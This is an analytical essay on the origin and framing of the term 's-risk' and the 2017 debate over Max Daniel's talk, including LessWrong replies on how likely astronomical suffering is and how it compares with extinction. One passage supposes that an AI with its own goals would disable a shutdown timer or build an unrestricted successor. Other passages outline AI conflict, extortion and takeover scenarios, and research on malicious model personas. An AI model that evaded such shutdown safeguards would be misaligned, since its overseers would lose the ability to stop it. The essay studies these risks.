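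Conflict can produce outcomes that neither side wants. Suppose two factions could split 100 units of resources evenly, but each spends 20 on weapons because it fears that the other will. They are left with 60 to share, and neither can safely disarm alone. Game theorists call a contest negative-sum when its losses exceed its gains, as they do here. Daniel's example was war. Countries sometimes accept a great deal of bloodshed to get what they want, though they rarely fight because they value it. In the notes, he gave factory farming as another example of severe suffering without evil intent. This is compatible with West's more hopeful argument about farmers, since the outcome depends on whether the cheapest method is painless.

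History supports Daniel's claim that conflict can cause severe suffering without sadism, but not that it could do so on a cosmic scale. Wars on Earth end, partly because the people fighting them run out of soldiers and money. Daniel didn't explain why a conflict between powerful AI systems would cause suffering so much greater or longer-lasting.

Daniel may also have dismissed evil intent too quickly. In his notes he wrote that it accounts for only "a tiny part" of what people should worry about. That doesn't follow just because evil intent is unlikely, since a system designed to cause suffering would presumably cause much more of it than one that did so as a side effect. Suppose accidental suffering has a 1 per cent chance and amounts to one unit, while deliberate suffering has a 0.01 per cent chance and amounts to 1,000 units. Deliberate suffering would then contribute ten times as much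 to the expected total. Daniel himself told a questioner after the talk that the worst outcomes often account for most of the expected harm.

### "Not much more unlikely"

Daniel supported the comparison with AI extinction by arguing that s-risks need only a few assumptions beyond those that people worried about AI already accept. They don't depend on anyone inventing a new technology or on hatred being common. His argument supports a weaker conclusion than the one he drew.

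Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that an uncontrolled AI system will wipe out humanity. For that system also to cause an s-risk, programs must be able to suffer, the system must have a use for programs that suffer, and it must run them in enormous numbers. If each of these conditions has a 50 per cent chance given the ones before it, the s-risk has a probability of 1.25 per cent, one-eighth that of extinction. If each has a 10 per cent chance, the probability is 0.01 per cent, one-thousandth that of extinction. Both cases add three assumptions, but the s-risk is "not much more unlikely" than extinction only in the first.

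On the other hand, some s-risks don't require an AI system to kill everyone first. People in full control of their technology could create voiceless minds, and several groups armed with AI could fight one another. These possibilities raise the total probability of s-risks, perhaps by a lot. Daniel described them but didn't say how much they added, so the comparison is best understood as his judgement.

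In the notes, Daniel went a little further and wrote that if someone worries about existential risk from AI but not about s-risks, "the burden of proof is on them". That is fair to people who accept every step of the paperclip story and have never asked what happens afterwards. But people who doubt that computer programs can suffer have a reason to treat the two risks differently, so it is less fair to them. Several of his scenarios depend on programs being able to suffer.

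The institute's later publications give different impressions of how likely s-risks are. Sotala and Gloor's article, submitted almost three months after the talk, described s-risks as comparable to extinction in both severity and probability. DiGiovanni writes in the later beginner's guide that the worst s-risks "seem much less likely" than human extinction. The claims aren't strictly contradictory, since DiGiovanni is discussing only the worst s-risks and Daniel was discussing all of them. But Daniel's title referred to the worst risks, so an audience could easily have assumed that his estimate did too.

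### The reply to Pascal

An argument that combines a terrible outcome with a doubtful probability is bound to remind people of Pascal's wager, the argument that one should follow religious commands however unlikely God's existence seems, because hell is too terrible to risk. In his notes, Daniel wrote that if readers remembered only one thing about the probability of s-risks, it should be that this is *not* Pascal's wager. The transcript of the talk has no such passage, so the Boston audience apparently never heard it.

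Daniel replied that the wager starts from one arbitrarily chosen collection of ancient books. Nobody can defensibly say that the hell described there is more likely than a rival hell for people who follow the wrong religion, so threats of hell give no guidance. Worries about s-risks, by contrast, draw on scientific theories and general knowledge of how the world works. One can consider all the evidence, assign probabilities to possible futures, and find that s-risks have a non-negligible probability.

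This answers the objection that the wager gives equal support to contradictory conclusions. Many people object instead that a tiny probability shouldn't determine what they do just because the stakes are enormous. To answer them, Daniel needed to show that the probability isn't tiny, but he wrote only that this kind of reasoning "could in principle" justify that conclusion. His reply is therefore only as strong as his comparison with AI extinction, and it works only for people who think AI extinction is reasonably likely.

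### Can anyone do anything?

Daniel called reducing s-risks "a pretty challenging task" and said nobody had found a simple solution. He argued that it was "at least minimally tractable" because people were already doing it. If some s-risks come from AI going wrong, some work on AI safety and policy already reduces them.

Daniel gave the example of policies that make it more likely that there will be a single AI system instead of many competing for power. Such policies would reduce the danger of conflict but do little about accidents, and a single system with the wrong goals would have no rival to stop it. Gloor had warned in 2016 that safety work that almost succeeds could make things worse, so we can't assume that all AI safety work helps, and Daniel said only that some of it does.

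He also wanted work aimed specifically at s-risks, and gave a different toy example in each version. In the talk, he imagined researchers who had failed to control an AI system but had at least ensured that it wouldn't create conscious simulations or worker programs. In the notes, he imagined a superintelligence that shuts down by default after 1,000 years. The shutdown would barely reduce extinction risk, because a system that was going to kill everyone would have plenty of time to do so. But it would prevent suffering from lasting for billions of years. It would also limit how far the suffering could spread, because even at the speed of light the system could reach at most 1,000 light years from Earth, a small part of our galaxy. Both examples illustrate what a targeted safeguard would achieve without establishing that anyone could build one. A system with goals of its own, for instance,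 would have a reason to remove the timer or build a successor without one.

His less direct proposals were international cooperation, which might prevent an AI arms race, and persuading people to extend moral concern to artificial minds. The proposal about moral concern appears in the transcript but not in the notes. He also suggested research into which measures would work best. Such research was a large part of FRI's work.

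Daniel then considered whether people would fund work that sounded so strange. He thought they might, because attitudes to superintelligent AI had changed. Ten years earlier, people had ridiculed worries about it or confused them with the *Terminator* films, but by 2017 Bill Gates had endorsed a book that discussed paperclip maximisers and mind crime.

This precedent is encouraging, but it is a single case that Daniel chose because it had succeeded, and many causes that seem strange never gain acceptance. The comparison is also weaker for s-risks than for extinction because, as Althaus and Gloor had pointed out, the victims of an s-risk may evoke little empathy. In the notes, Daniel sensibly made success conditional on "solid arguments", but good arguments alone may not make up for a lack of empathy.

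He said less about neglectedness, largely following the 2016 paper. He argued that some existing work on existential risk happened to help with s-risks, but few people were looking for the measures that would reduce them most.

### AI before asteroids

In the talk, Daniel said that AI could cause either human extinction or a future much worse than extinction. He thought an asteroid or a deadly pandemic might kill everyone but was unlikely to lead to such a future. He therefore told listeners who hadn't considered s-risks before that they now had a reason to care more about AI relative to other existential risks. In the notes he made a similar point about disaster shelters, which might help humanity survive but wouldn't, to a first approximation, change what kind of future the survivors had.

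This conclusion requires much weaker assumptions than the rest of the talk. Someone who thinks s-risks are a hundred times less likely than extinction, and who values happiness and suffering equally, can still accept that s-risks add something to the case for work on AI and almost nothing to the case for deflecting asteroids. How much they add depends on the disputed numbers. Pandemics may be a partial exception, since Althaus and Gloor had noted that a society rebuilt after a disaster could turn out worse than ours.

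Daniel didn't expect to convert everyone. He thought people's basic moral views differed and the factual questions were too complex for quick agreement, so some would go on working mainly on extinction and others on s-risks. He ended by comparing those who want to shape the far future to passengers in a vehicle on a long journey through difficult country. The weather on the horizon ranges from a terrible thunderstorm to the most beautiful summer day. Some passengers care most about avoiding the storm and others about reaching the sunshine, and nobody can see far enough to know where each road leads. He suggested that they compare maps and find a way to handle their disagreements without derailing the vehicle.

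The metaphor leaves out the possibility that extinction would be better than a future with a serious chance of vast suffering, as some suffering-focused views hold. In a reply to a comment under his notes, Daniel wrote that it would be a tragedy if some altruists pushed for extinction while others pushed against it, because everyone involved would lose by their own standards. He thought the two sides would ideally agree on a fair share of resources to spend on changing the probability of extinction, though he doubted that they could ever do more than approximate such a deal.

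## Why did the institute tie the new term to existential risk?

In a September 2016 paper, Althaus and Gloor urged people to distinguish suffering risks from existential risks. In June 2017 Daniel, speaking for the same institute, introduced s-risks as a subclass of existential risks. Gloor adopted the new framing in his article with Sotala that August.

The change was less clear-cut than the dates suggest. According to the transcript, Daniel began by promising to explain s-risks by "contrasting them with the more familiar existential risks", but a few sentences later he described them as a subclass of existential risks. He then contrasted them with extinction.

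Nobody at FRI seems to have published an explanation of the name "s-risk". Tomasik, whom Althaus and Gloor credited with the term, apparently never discussed the choice, and the 2013 poll that Timelines lists was about what to call the organisation. Althaus wrote about where the term first appeared and Gloor about why its definition changed, but neither explained why it was modelled on "x-risk".

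At the time, Althaus, Gloor and Daniel gave some reasons for their framing. In 2019 and 2020, they or their colleagues described how they preferred to present their ideas, but these first-hand accounts are late and mostly about other decisions. The rest of the answer has to be inferred from the wording and the audience.

### Room in Bostrom's definition

The simplest explanation is that s-risks already counted as existential risks. Daniel gave this reason on stage, saying that they were "conceptually included" in Bostrom's concept. ignoranceprior and the other wiki editors agreed, writing that most existential risks would reduce the number of conscious experiences, but that s-risks are a useful reminder that some are frightening because of the bad experiences they would cause.

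This shows that the classification was available, but not why FRI adopted it in 2017. Bostrom's definition was the same in 2016, when Althaus and Gloor quoted it to call it "unfortunate", so it can't explain the change. Daniel's wording also suggests that he was making a choice, since in both the talk and the notes he said he would "like to" introduce s-risks as a subclass of existential risks. His audience was new to the idea, and starting from a concept they already knew was an obvious way to teach it.

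### When "existential" came to mean "extinction"

Althaus and Gloor stated a different concern in 2016, that people often used "existential risk" interchangeably with "risks of extinction" and so left out the quality of the future. A footnote in the Center on Long-Term Risk's text of the paper gives two examples. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge described its subject in its mission statement as "human extinction-level risks". In the article "We're Underestimating the Risk of Human Extinction", the journalist Ross Andersen reported Bostrom's view that people understand extinction risks poorly and then referred to "these existential risks".

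Neither example quite proves the point. Extinction risks are existential risks, so Andersen was correct to use the broader term for them, and a research centre can study one kind of existential risk without believing that there are no others. But someone who learned the term from either source would have had no reason to think it covered anything except extinction, which is enough to explain why Althaus and Gloor were worried.

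Others at FRI reported the same habit. Daniel told his audience that he had seen people in the movement equate the two terms, explicitly or implicitly, which he called a clear mistake. Sotala and Gloor began their abstract by noting that people often understood existential risk "mainly as the risk of human extinction".

Support from outside the institute came later, in July 2019, when Beckstead (2019) advised writers in *Guidelines for Discussing Longtermism and Existential Risks* not to leave readers thinking that longtermism, the view that improving the far future should be a leading priority, is only about preventing extinction. Bostrom, Shulman, the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill, and several organisations including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute endorsed the guidelines. Their endorsement is good evidence that people outside FRI thought the misunderstanding worth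 preventing, though they were also responding to a request for cooperation.

The Cambridge centre later broadened its description. The EA Forum post *Question about terminology for lesser x-risks and s-risks* quotes the centre's front page as referring to "human extinction or civilisational collapse". This description still leaves out a civilisation that survives, prospers and causes suffering on a vast scale.

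A wish to correct this misunderstanding fits both the paper and the talk, although they responded differently to people using "existential risk" too narrowly. In 2016, Althaus and Gloor more or less gave up the term and found a new one for what it no longer covered. In 2017, Daniel insisted on the broad meaning and pointed to the part that people had forgotten. The wish to correct the misunderstanding therefore explains why FRI defined its term in relation to existential risk, but not why it changed its approach.

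### An audience that already worried about AI

Persuasion better explains the move. Daniel's title describes s-risks as the worst existential risks, which makes sense only if they are existential risks. His listeners included people who had already decided that existential risks mattered most. Classifying s-risks as existential risks meant that these people only had to look at a neglected part of a cause they already supported, rather than be persuaded to take on a new one.

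Daniel's argument about probability had the same appeal, because people who already worried about AI had to accept only a few more assumptions. He was also recruiting, and told the audience that FRI occupied an important niche and that he would like more people to join it.

The name probably helped too. "S-risk" sounds like "x-risk", so anyone who knew the older term could guess roughly what kind of thing the new one referred to, and a reader in 2017 called it catchy for such people. But nobody involved has confirmed choosing the name for this effect. The resemblance also doesn't show that its inventors thought of s-risks as existential risks, since parallel labels are just as useful for drawing a contrast, which is how Althaus and Gloor first used them.

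Some evidence suggests that FRI did not plan the new framing as a way to win over people worried about AI. Daniel rejected the inference from "worst" to "most important", which would have taken full advantage of his talk's title. Althaus was puzzled that the talk had so much more effect than the paper, and he could probably have explained this if FRI had planned the framing that way. His puzzlement is weak evidence, though, because he may not have been involved in preparing the talk.

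### Compromise with people who wanted to prevent extinction

The paper and the talk both ended with appeals for cooperation between people worried about s-risks and people trying to prevent extinction, so cooperation is the best-documented aim of the four. However, the 2016 and 2017 texts contain no statement that the authors chose the name or the classification to promote it. That link is a natural inference, because people find it easier to work together if they see themselves as part of the same field. A commenter on the EA Forum later made the same guess, recalling a divide between people worried about s-risks, who tended to be suffering-focused, and people worried about existential risks, who tended to be classical utilitarians. The commenter thought the framing might have helped the two sides start cooperating.

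The closest thing to a first-hand account of the paper is a comment Gloor wrote in June 2017, in the LessWrong discussion of Daniel's notes. A reader had pointed out that someone could read the paper's summary, introduction and conclusion without learning that its authors might think s-risks far more important than other risks. Gloor replied that he was confident of that conclusion only for people who think reducing suffering matters much more than promoting happiness. He and Althaus had therefore written the paper "in a deliberately 'balanced' way", presenting the different perspectives and making no very strong claims. He also admitted that it was "concerning" that neither the paper nor his earlier report on AI safety had conveyed that more people should worry about s-risks.

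Gloor said the paper was balanced for the sake of accuracy. Its conclusion depended on a person's values, so he and Althaus didn't want to present it as though it followed for everyone. A balanced paper is also easier for opponents to accept, but he didn't mention that. His comment came after the talk, so it can't show that dissatisfaction with the paper led Daniel to a bolder framing.

Better evidence on diplomacy comes from *EAF's Guidelines for Discussing Astronomical Stakes (shared)* (Vollmer, Torges and colleagues, 2019), which advises people who write about suffering in the far future. EAF is the Effective Altruism Foundation, and the four authors included Althaus and Gloor. They wrote that their community had "always taken great pains" to avoid encouraging anyone to raise the risk of extinction or to act violently.

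Vollmer and colleagues were afraid of what someone might do if they thought the future would probably contain more bad than good, believed in always maximising expected value by their own lights, regardless of common sense or other people's values, and took ideas seriously enough to act on them literally. That person might decide to interfere with efforts to prevent extinction, or do something worse. Vollmer and colleagues already argued against disregarding common sense and other people's values in this way. They didn't want to discourage people from taking ideas seriously, which they considered central to effective altruism. But they recognised that their own work could make people more pessimistic about the future, so they recommended writing about practical ways to reduce s-risks without discussing how the future could be bad overall.

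The term "s-risk" suits that advice very well. People who accept that there is a *risk* of astronomical suffering can try to reduce it and still hope that humanity survives, whereas people who accept that the future will be bad overall have to ask whether there should be a future at all. Tomasik's 2011 essay, with its pessimism about space colonisation, raises that question immediately, while Daniel's talk mostly avoids it. It is uncertain whether Althaus and Gloor saw this advantage in 2016. The word "always" is their own description of their past conduct, written when they had a strong interest in being trusted. Still, the closing paragraphs of the 2016 paper show the same attitude.

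In 2019 Vollmer and colleagues also expected to benefit from being cooperative. They hoped for regular research retreats with leading AI alignment researchers, better access to large donors and talented people, and advice from senior researchers. They expected to lose access to the most valuable networks and to AI alignment work if their community got a reputation for wanting extinction. So compromise and persuasion weren't really competing motives. For discussions of near-term suffering, they suggested that writers say "everyone agrees suffering is bad" instead of referring to suffering-focused views, because this might be "more cooperative (and also more convincing)". Daniel had taken the same approach to the far future in 2017.

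Beckstead responded with guidelines meant to make organisations concerned with existential risk more attentive to suffering-focused readers. He asked writers to point out assumptions those readers might reject, such as that future lives will be good on average. He also suggested that writers mention ways to prevent astronomical harms where appropriate, and he put this in bold because it was especially important to EAF. His recommended reading included the 2016 paper and the notes for Daniel's talk.

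Both sets of guidelines circulated privately at first. On 2 November 2019 Knutsson wrote to Stefan Torges, who had helped write the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) guidelines, with questions about them and asked whether he could make the replies public. EAF later published links to the guidelines in a discussion of its plans for 2020. One reader there noticed that EAF asked its side to include some of the best arguments against their own views and to mention how widely effective altruists accepted them, while Beckstead asked his side to discuss the other group's practical concerns. The reader thought the exchange might still be fair, but someone who puts suffering first could reasonably think that EAF had conceded more.

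### What the framing cost

Daniel tried to make "worst" true by definition, but his definition wasn't strict enough. Bostrom's definition of existential risk requires a *drastic* loss of potential, so a small decrease in the value of the future doesn't count. The early definitions of s-risk had no similar test of how much an outcome mattered to the future as a whole. Vollmer and colleagues acknowledged the difference in 2019 and wrote that they were working on a definition limited to the most important scenarios, which they compared to Bostrom's. They expected to adopt it by the end of the year.

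The classification can also hide a conflict between reducing extinction risk and reducing s-risks. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 20 per cent chance of extinction and, if humanity survives, a 1 per cent chance of an s-risk coming about. Assume too that extinction itself causes no further suffering. The total chance of an existential catastrophe is then 20 per cent plus 1 per cent of the remaining 80, or 20.8 per cent. If somebody halves the risk of extinction, the total falls to 10.9 per cent, which is a great success for anyone who counts all existential risks together. But the chance of an s-risk rises from 0.8 to 0.9 per cent, because humanity is more likely to survive. Separate names for the two risks, as Althaus and Gloor recommended, make this easy to see.

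Others on the EA Forum later raised related complaints. One was surprised that the institute chose a framing that partly hid s-risks behind their "larger more popular brother". Another suspected that people include s-risks when arguing that existential risks matter, then go back to discussing extinction and the permanent loss of human control. If that happens often, classing s-risks as existential risks has made the original confusion harder to spot, because people who neglect s-risks can reply that the definition covers them.

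FRI's interest in s-risks grew out of suffering-focused ethics, and Althaus and Gloor wrote in their introduction that s-risks should come before extinction risks "from this perspective in particular". But according to the transcript, Daniel never used the phrase "suffering-focused ethics" in Boston. He told the audience that all plausible ethical views count intense involuntary suffering as bad. The phrase appears in his notes, but in a passage that he or his colleagues updated in June 2019.

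Daniel's approach is defensible because he was right that almost every moral view counts vast suffering as bad. A person doesn't have to belong to a particular school of ethics to want to prevent it. After the talk, a questioner asked whether beings with very bad lives might still prefer to exist. Daniel said that there would usually be practical reasons to respect such preferences, but he found it implausible that no amount of suffering could be worse than not existing. He asked the audience to compare an hour of torture with an hour of sleep, during which they would experience nothing. Most people would choose the sleep. This modest premise is enough to show that some futures would be worse than an empty one.

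Daniel's points about torture don't show that preventing those futures should come first. He wrote in his notes that suffering is undesirable "all else being equal", but all else is not equal when people choose between causes. A classical utilitarian can agree with everything he said about torture and still work only on preventing extinction. Vollmer and colleagues acknowledged in 2019 that most researchers working to reduce suffering expected the long-term future to be very positive "on empirical grounds". The best case for concentrating on s-risks therefore depended on "fairly strong normative assumptions" or on how neglected the problem was.

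The claim of common ground has some practical importance because s-risks are neglected. If almost nobody works on them, a person who gives suffering no special weight might still find that a little money or research does a lot of good there. But this person would also have to be convinced that the work is tractable, which doesn't follow from agreeing that suffering is bad.

### Later names and descriptions

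After 2017 the Effective Altruism Foundation described its aims without reference to existential risk. In its plans for 2018, posted on the EA Forum, it set out a vision of "a world without extreme suffering" and referred to s-risks as dystopian outcomes to steer away from. A year later it wrote that it was concentrating on the worst s-risks from advanced AI. In its plans for 2020, also on the EA Forum, it described its mission as building a global community of researchers and professionals working to reduce risks of astronomical suffering.

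In March 2020 the foundation stopped using its own name and renamed FRI. The Center on Long-Term Risk (2020) explained that the name "Foundational Research Institute" had seemed confusing and grandiose for such a small group. The staff had moved to London, and "institute" is a protected term in the United Kingdom. They collected more than 600 ideas for a short, descriptive name that would sound respectable, including to academics.

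They also decided to leave "suffering" out of the name and put it in the tagline and mission statement. In their experience, academics and others outside effective altruism associated the word with direct charity or activism on near-term causes. They thought "risk" would still convey, to some degree, their focus on preventing bad outcomes.

This is the only published account of how the group chose a name, and it shows that in 2020 they thought carefully about how audiences would react to the words "suffering" and "risk". Someone probably considered such reactions in 2016 too, but "s-risk" was a term for effective altruists, many of whom already knew what an x-risk was, while the 2020 name had to work for people outside that community.

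The term remained in use. *Leadership change at the Center on Long-Term Risk*, which announced that Jesse Clifton was stepping down as executive director, describes the organisation's work as research and community building "aimed at reducing s-risk". On the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page, which lists work up to 2026, the staff describe their goal as addressing "worst-case risks" from the development and deployment of advanced AI. A reader had objected to a similar phrase in 2018, when the foundation used it for all s-risks.

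Two research agendas now cover most of the Center's work. The first is about safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how AI systems bargain that would leave every party better off whatever strategies they started with. The researchers hope these changes can help prevent catastrophic conflict between AI systems, one of the routes to an s-risk that Daniel described in Boston. The second is about model personas, the characters that language models adopt, and especially how training can produce malicious ones.

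Niels Warncke begins his 2026 agenda for the work on personas by stating the Center's overall mission, which is to reduce "the risk of astronomical suffering from powerful AI, or s-risks". In a *Nature* paper for a wider audience, he and his co-authors reported that language models trained on the narrow task of writing insecure code can become malicious in unrelated conversations. The paper's abstract mentions neither suffering nor existential risk.

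## How did readers respond in 2017?

The people who answered Daniel in 2017 argued about how likely suffering on a cosmic scale was and whether preventing it required any work that people weren't already doing. Few denied that such suffering would be terrible.

### Questions in Boston

After the talk, a moderator relayed questions from the audience, several of whom asked whether an s-risk could arise without AI or uploaded brains. According to the transcript, Daniel answered that the most plausible scenarios involve artificial sentience, because it would presumably be easy to create artificial minds in very large numbers. He compared s-risks to wars and epidemics, in which a few extreme cases account for most of the deaths. But he could also imagine a messier future in which many factions control AI and some new technology causes suffering much as factory farming does, through economic motives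 and indifference. That example still involves AI, so it didn't quite answer the question.

The moderator then asked why anyone should care about a brain made of silicon. Daniel asked the audience to imagine replacing a brain's neurons one at a time with chips that do the same job. Replacing a single neuron wouldn't seem to make anyone less sentient, and it is hard to pick the step at which people should stop caring. This is a good reason to take artificial minds seriously, but not a proof, because small changes can add up to a large one even if nobody can say which change made the difference, as when a man goes bald one hair at a time.

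Another question was why a superintelligence would run minds that suffer when it could run minds that feel nothing. Daniel pointed to machine learning, in which programs often learn by trial and error from signals that measure their performance. He worried that designers might still use such signals when programs became more sentient, though he didn't claim that current programs suffer much. He also noted that people who can't feel pain have great difficulty avoiding injury.

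The analogy doesn't show whether the signals have to hurt. In many standard set-ups, adding the same amount to every reward leaves the best behaviour unchanged, so a program could learn the same behaviour from small and large rewards as from punishments and rewards. Nobody knows whether a negative number would feel worse to a program than a small positive one, or whether either would feel like anything. A LessWrong commenter raised the related possibility that pain evolved as a rough measure of how badly an animal is doing, and that an AI system able to calculate this directly might not need it.

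The moderator also asked whether a being with a very bad life might still prefer to exist. Daniel answered by comparing torture with sleep. He imagined such a being arguing with him for its right to keep existing, and expected people with different ethical views to largely agree on how to take its wishes into account. His answer suits a being that already exists and can object, but many s-risks concern beings that don't exist yet and so have no wishes to consider.

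The last question was what to do if nobody has solved moral philosophy before superintelligence arrives. Daniel thought that fairly likely.

### A million times worse

Sotala shared Daniel's notes on LessWrong, where they received 106 comments, compared with four for the 2016 paper. The user cousin_it wrote that an s-risk could be more than a million times worse than an extinction without being a million times less likely, which would make s-risks the right priority, and asked whether anybody had a good counterargument.

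Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, guessed that s-risks were about 100 times less likely than the risks people already worked on, and that the available ways of reducing them were perhaps 10 times less effective. On these figures, an s-risk would have to be 1,000 times as bad as those other risks for work on it to be equally valuable. If it were a million times as bad, work on it would be 1,000 times as valuable, and Christiano agreed that anyone who accepted the million-fold figure should be mainly concerned with s-risks.

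However, he rejected cousin_it's figure of a million. He argued that people should compare the expected badness of the two outcomes, whereas the figure made sense only as an average of the possible ratios between them. Choosing one method over the other can reverse the conclusion.

Suppose a hellish future is always worth −2,000,000 units. There is a 25 per cent chance that happiness can be as intense as suffering, in which case a good future is worth 2,000,000. Otherwise happiness is much harder to produce, and a good future is worth only 2. Hell is therefore either exactly as bad as utopia is good, or a million times as bad. The average of those ratios is about 750,000. But the expected value of a good future is about 500,000, because the 25 per cent chance of a very good one counts for almost everything. Hell is only about 4 times as bad as that. With Christiano's factor of 1,000, work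 on extinction is then 250 times more valuable than work on s-risks. (Christiano put the chance that good things could be as efficient as bad ones above 25 per cent, but the other numbers are only an illustration.)

This calculation depends on holding the badness of hell fixed. If a good future is instead always worth 2, and hell is worth either −2 or −2,000,000, then hell is on average 750,000 times as bad as a good future is good, and work on s-risks comes out 750 times more valuable. Christiano's method is natural for someone who is unsure how much happiness a future civilisation could produce with its resources, because that uncertainty concerns the good future. It is less clearly right for someone who is unsure how much suffering matters morally, since there is then no obvious choice of which value to hold fixed. This is a version of the two-envelopes problem, and Christiano linked to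 a post by Tomasik that dealt with it.

Christiano also doubted the scenarios in the talk. He thought that even someone who cared only about suffering should worry almost entirely about *optimised* suffering, which an agent deliberately makes as intense as its resources allow. He thought only two of Daniel's routes to an s-risk, conflict and unknown causes, were likely to produce such suffering. Daniel had instead emphasised accidents and put little weight on evil intent.

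Gloor's position was between the two. He expected most bad futures to contain accidental suffering, which would be extremely bad by today's standards but far milder than optimised suffering. He also expected more futures to be optimised for good outcomes than for bad ones. He therefore thought that people who believed happiness could be as intense as suffering should probably still put existential risk first. He did not share their belief about happiness, and found the argument for it unconvincing.

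### Could happiness match suffering?

That argument came from Shulman's 2012 blog post *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, which defends the premise that pleasure and pain take the same energy to produce. His optimism about rich civilisations rests on this premise. He noted that life on Earth uses only a tiny part of the Sun's energy, and animal nervous systems use less still, so an advanced civilisation could produce far more pleasure or pain than present-day animals do.

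On LessWrong, cousin_it objected that pain is easier to produce than anything people would call a good life, because pain needs only a mind in the right state, whereas people also value things outside their own heads. As a test, the user imagined creating one box full of pleasure and another full of pain, using the same resources for each, and predicted that most people would refuse to create the pair.

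Shulman replied in the thread, agreeing that with present technology it is much easier to torture people than to make them correspondingly happy. He gave an evolutionary reason. Animals don't look for ways to increase their own pain, so there was no selection pressure to make pain hard to trigger. They do look for shortcuts to pleasure, so evolution limited these shortcuts. Food becomes less enjoyable on a full stomach, boredom limits play, and populations with long access to alcohol evolve resistance to it. Shulman thought that engineers with full control over a nervous system could remove these limits and create pleasures for which people would accept the worst pains, at roughly one second of pain per second of pleasure.

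He also questioned the test with the boxes, because people usually imagine extreme torture on one side and something mild on the other. Nobody has experienced the pleasures he had in mind, but he argued that they should still count if unfamiliar suffering does. He asked readers to imagine having pain asymbolia, a condition in which people recognise pain without suffering from it. Readers with the condition would presumably still object to the torture of others, although they had never suffered that way.

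cousin_it accepted that such minds were possible but doubted that people would, on reflection, want to give them the universe. The user was also wary of modifying human minds to enjoy new pleasures, because a series of changes that each seemed harmless might end with a person who valued something absurd. This is a reasonable worry, but it is about whether people should make the change. Shulman's claim was about how good the resulting experiences would be.

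Two later replies came from the suffering-focused side. In August 2017 Knutsson wrote that he wouldn't dispute that future beings could each feel more pleasure and pain than humans do. He focused on Shulman's claims about energy and about the intensity of pleasure and pain. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection* challenges the idea that pleasure and pain have matching scales. On one view of motivation, people mainly act to satisfy needs and desires that bother them to varying degrees, so there may be nothing better than a perfectly contented state. Some Epicureans similarly held that pleasure reaches its limit when all pain is gone. If so, the worst suffering has no equally intense opposite, and no amount of engineering could create one.

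These views would defeat Shulman's argument, but they are controversial. Many people think their enjoyment of music or of falling in love was more than relief from a need. A weakness of Shulman's claim is that no one has built the nervous systems it describes. The question was very important in the thread because Christiano's reply to the million-to-one figure depended on there being a fair chance that Shulman was right.

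### Many ways to fail

Althaus replied to cousin_it with an argument about probability. He said that most people's idea of a good future requires many conditions to hold at once, including little pain, boredom, injustice, loneliness or early death. A bad future needs only one failure, as he and Gloor had argued in 2016. His examples included sadistic programmers and a totalitarian government. As a sign of this, he observed that even a poor writer can invent a convincing dystopia, while hardly anyone can describe a utopia in detail.

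Althaus anticipated the objection that a well-designed AI system with human values might achieve all the good conditions at once. He answered that building one would also require many things to go right. The bigger difficulty is that most failures don't lead to vast suffering. Many would kill everyone, and others would leave a mediocre world. Althaus's point makes utopia less likely, but it doesn't show how the remaining probability is split between an empty universe and a hellish one. His example of writers may have more to do with storytelling, since plots need trouble.

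Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor to LessWrong, had already noticed another gap in cousin_it's argument, which moved from the claim that suffering is easier to produce to the claim that its maximum is larger. Dai replied that human values might take more time and care to satisfy without requiring much more matter or energy, in which case the best and worst futures could still be about equally extreme.

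To explain the danger, cousin_it described the possible superintelligences as a landscape. Most of it is a flat plain of systems that simply kill everyone. One tall, narrow peak represents a system that shares human values, and around it is a far deeper pit of systems that almost share them. In this picture, someone who thinks they are more likely to fall into the pit than reach the peak should prefer the plain.

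Another reader disputed the picture's assumption that terrible systems are close to good ones, arguing that a person who asks for chocolate ice cream might get strawberry by mistake, but hardly hot pepper extract. Someone replied with the mistake that worried Yudkowsky, a single wrong sign in the code. That error could happen, but engineers can look for it, and it doesn't make every near miss a hell. cousin_it conceded as much, then argued that even a 1 per cent chance of hell might cancel out a hundred good universes. For that to hold, hell must be about a hundred times as bad as utopia is good, so the argument again depends on whether happiness can match suffering.

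### Was there anything new to do?

Dai thought work on s-risks wasn't very different from other work on existential risk. In his view, preventing astronomical suffering would probably require an AI system with good values that could spread through the universe and stop suffering wherever it arose, including among aliens. People trying to prevent AI catastrophes were already trying to build such a system. But he accepted that the community had grown enough for some of its members to specialise in s-risks.

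Christiano asked whether this plan would help. He thought the most likely reason to create suffering on purpose was to threaten a civilisation that hates it, a danger Althaus and Gloor had described in 2016. Someone concerned only with suffering therefore couldn't assume that another compassionate civilisation would make the universe better, even if its intentions were good. He guessed that mature compassionate civilisations reduce suffering overall, because the threats probably target immature ones, but he had not thought about it much.

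Dai preferred to keep civilisation going and leave the question to wiser successors, who could still change course if compassion turned out to do harm. Gloor wasn't sure they would be able to change course, because some parts of an AI system, such as its starting assumptions or its theory of how to make decisions, might have to be exactly right from the beginning.

Christiano thought that if threats are the main danger, people worried about s-risks might achieve more by spreading a firm commitment never to give in to extortion than by spreading concern for suffering. But he considered this work less urgent than AI alignment, because most of it could wait. He was more enthusiastic about research into s-risks, and thought some of it worthwhile even for people who weigh happiness and suffering about equally.

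He proposed a compromise in which everyone would spend some time on s-risks and take the easy opportunities, while suffering-focused altruists would do less that tended towards the destruction of the world. Sotala replied, with a smiley, "I support this compromise and agree not to destroy the world." Another reader reported a gut feeling that seeing intelligent people take s-risks seriously made destroying the world less tempting, but didn't claim to endorse the temptation. The Effective Altruism Foundation later wrote guidelines to guard against the possibility raised in both comments.

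Christiano also wanted to discourage people from spreading suffering-focused values, partly because he associated them with a distrust of philosophical reflection. When Sotala asked what he meant, Christiano said that Tomasik had publicly treated most future changes in people's values as drift rather than improvement. Gloor gave a more general reason for the association. People who think suffering should come first have an incentive to get others to take a position on it now, whereas people who expect good futures to balance bad ones lose little by recommending a long period of reflection. He said that recommending reflection is better for cooperation, because everyone can work on AI systems that help people reflect.

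### An old idea with a catchy name

One of the longest disputes was about whether Daniel had introduced anything new. cousin_it had praised the web novel *Unsong* for making the point before everyone else. In the novel, the philosopher Peter Singer declares that the most important task for effective altruists is to destroy Hell. The user komponisto found this praise strange, having thought that s-risks were part of the site's conventional wisdom all along. It reminded komponisto of people who talked as though nobody had worried about AI until Bostrom wrote *Superintelligence*.

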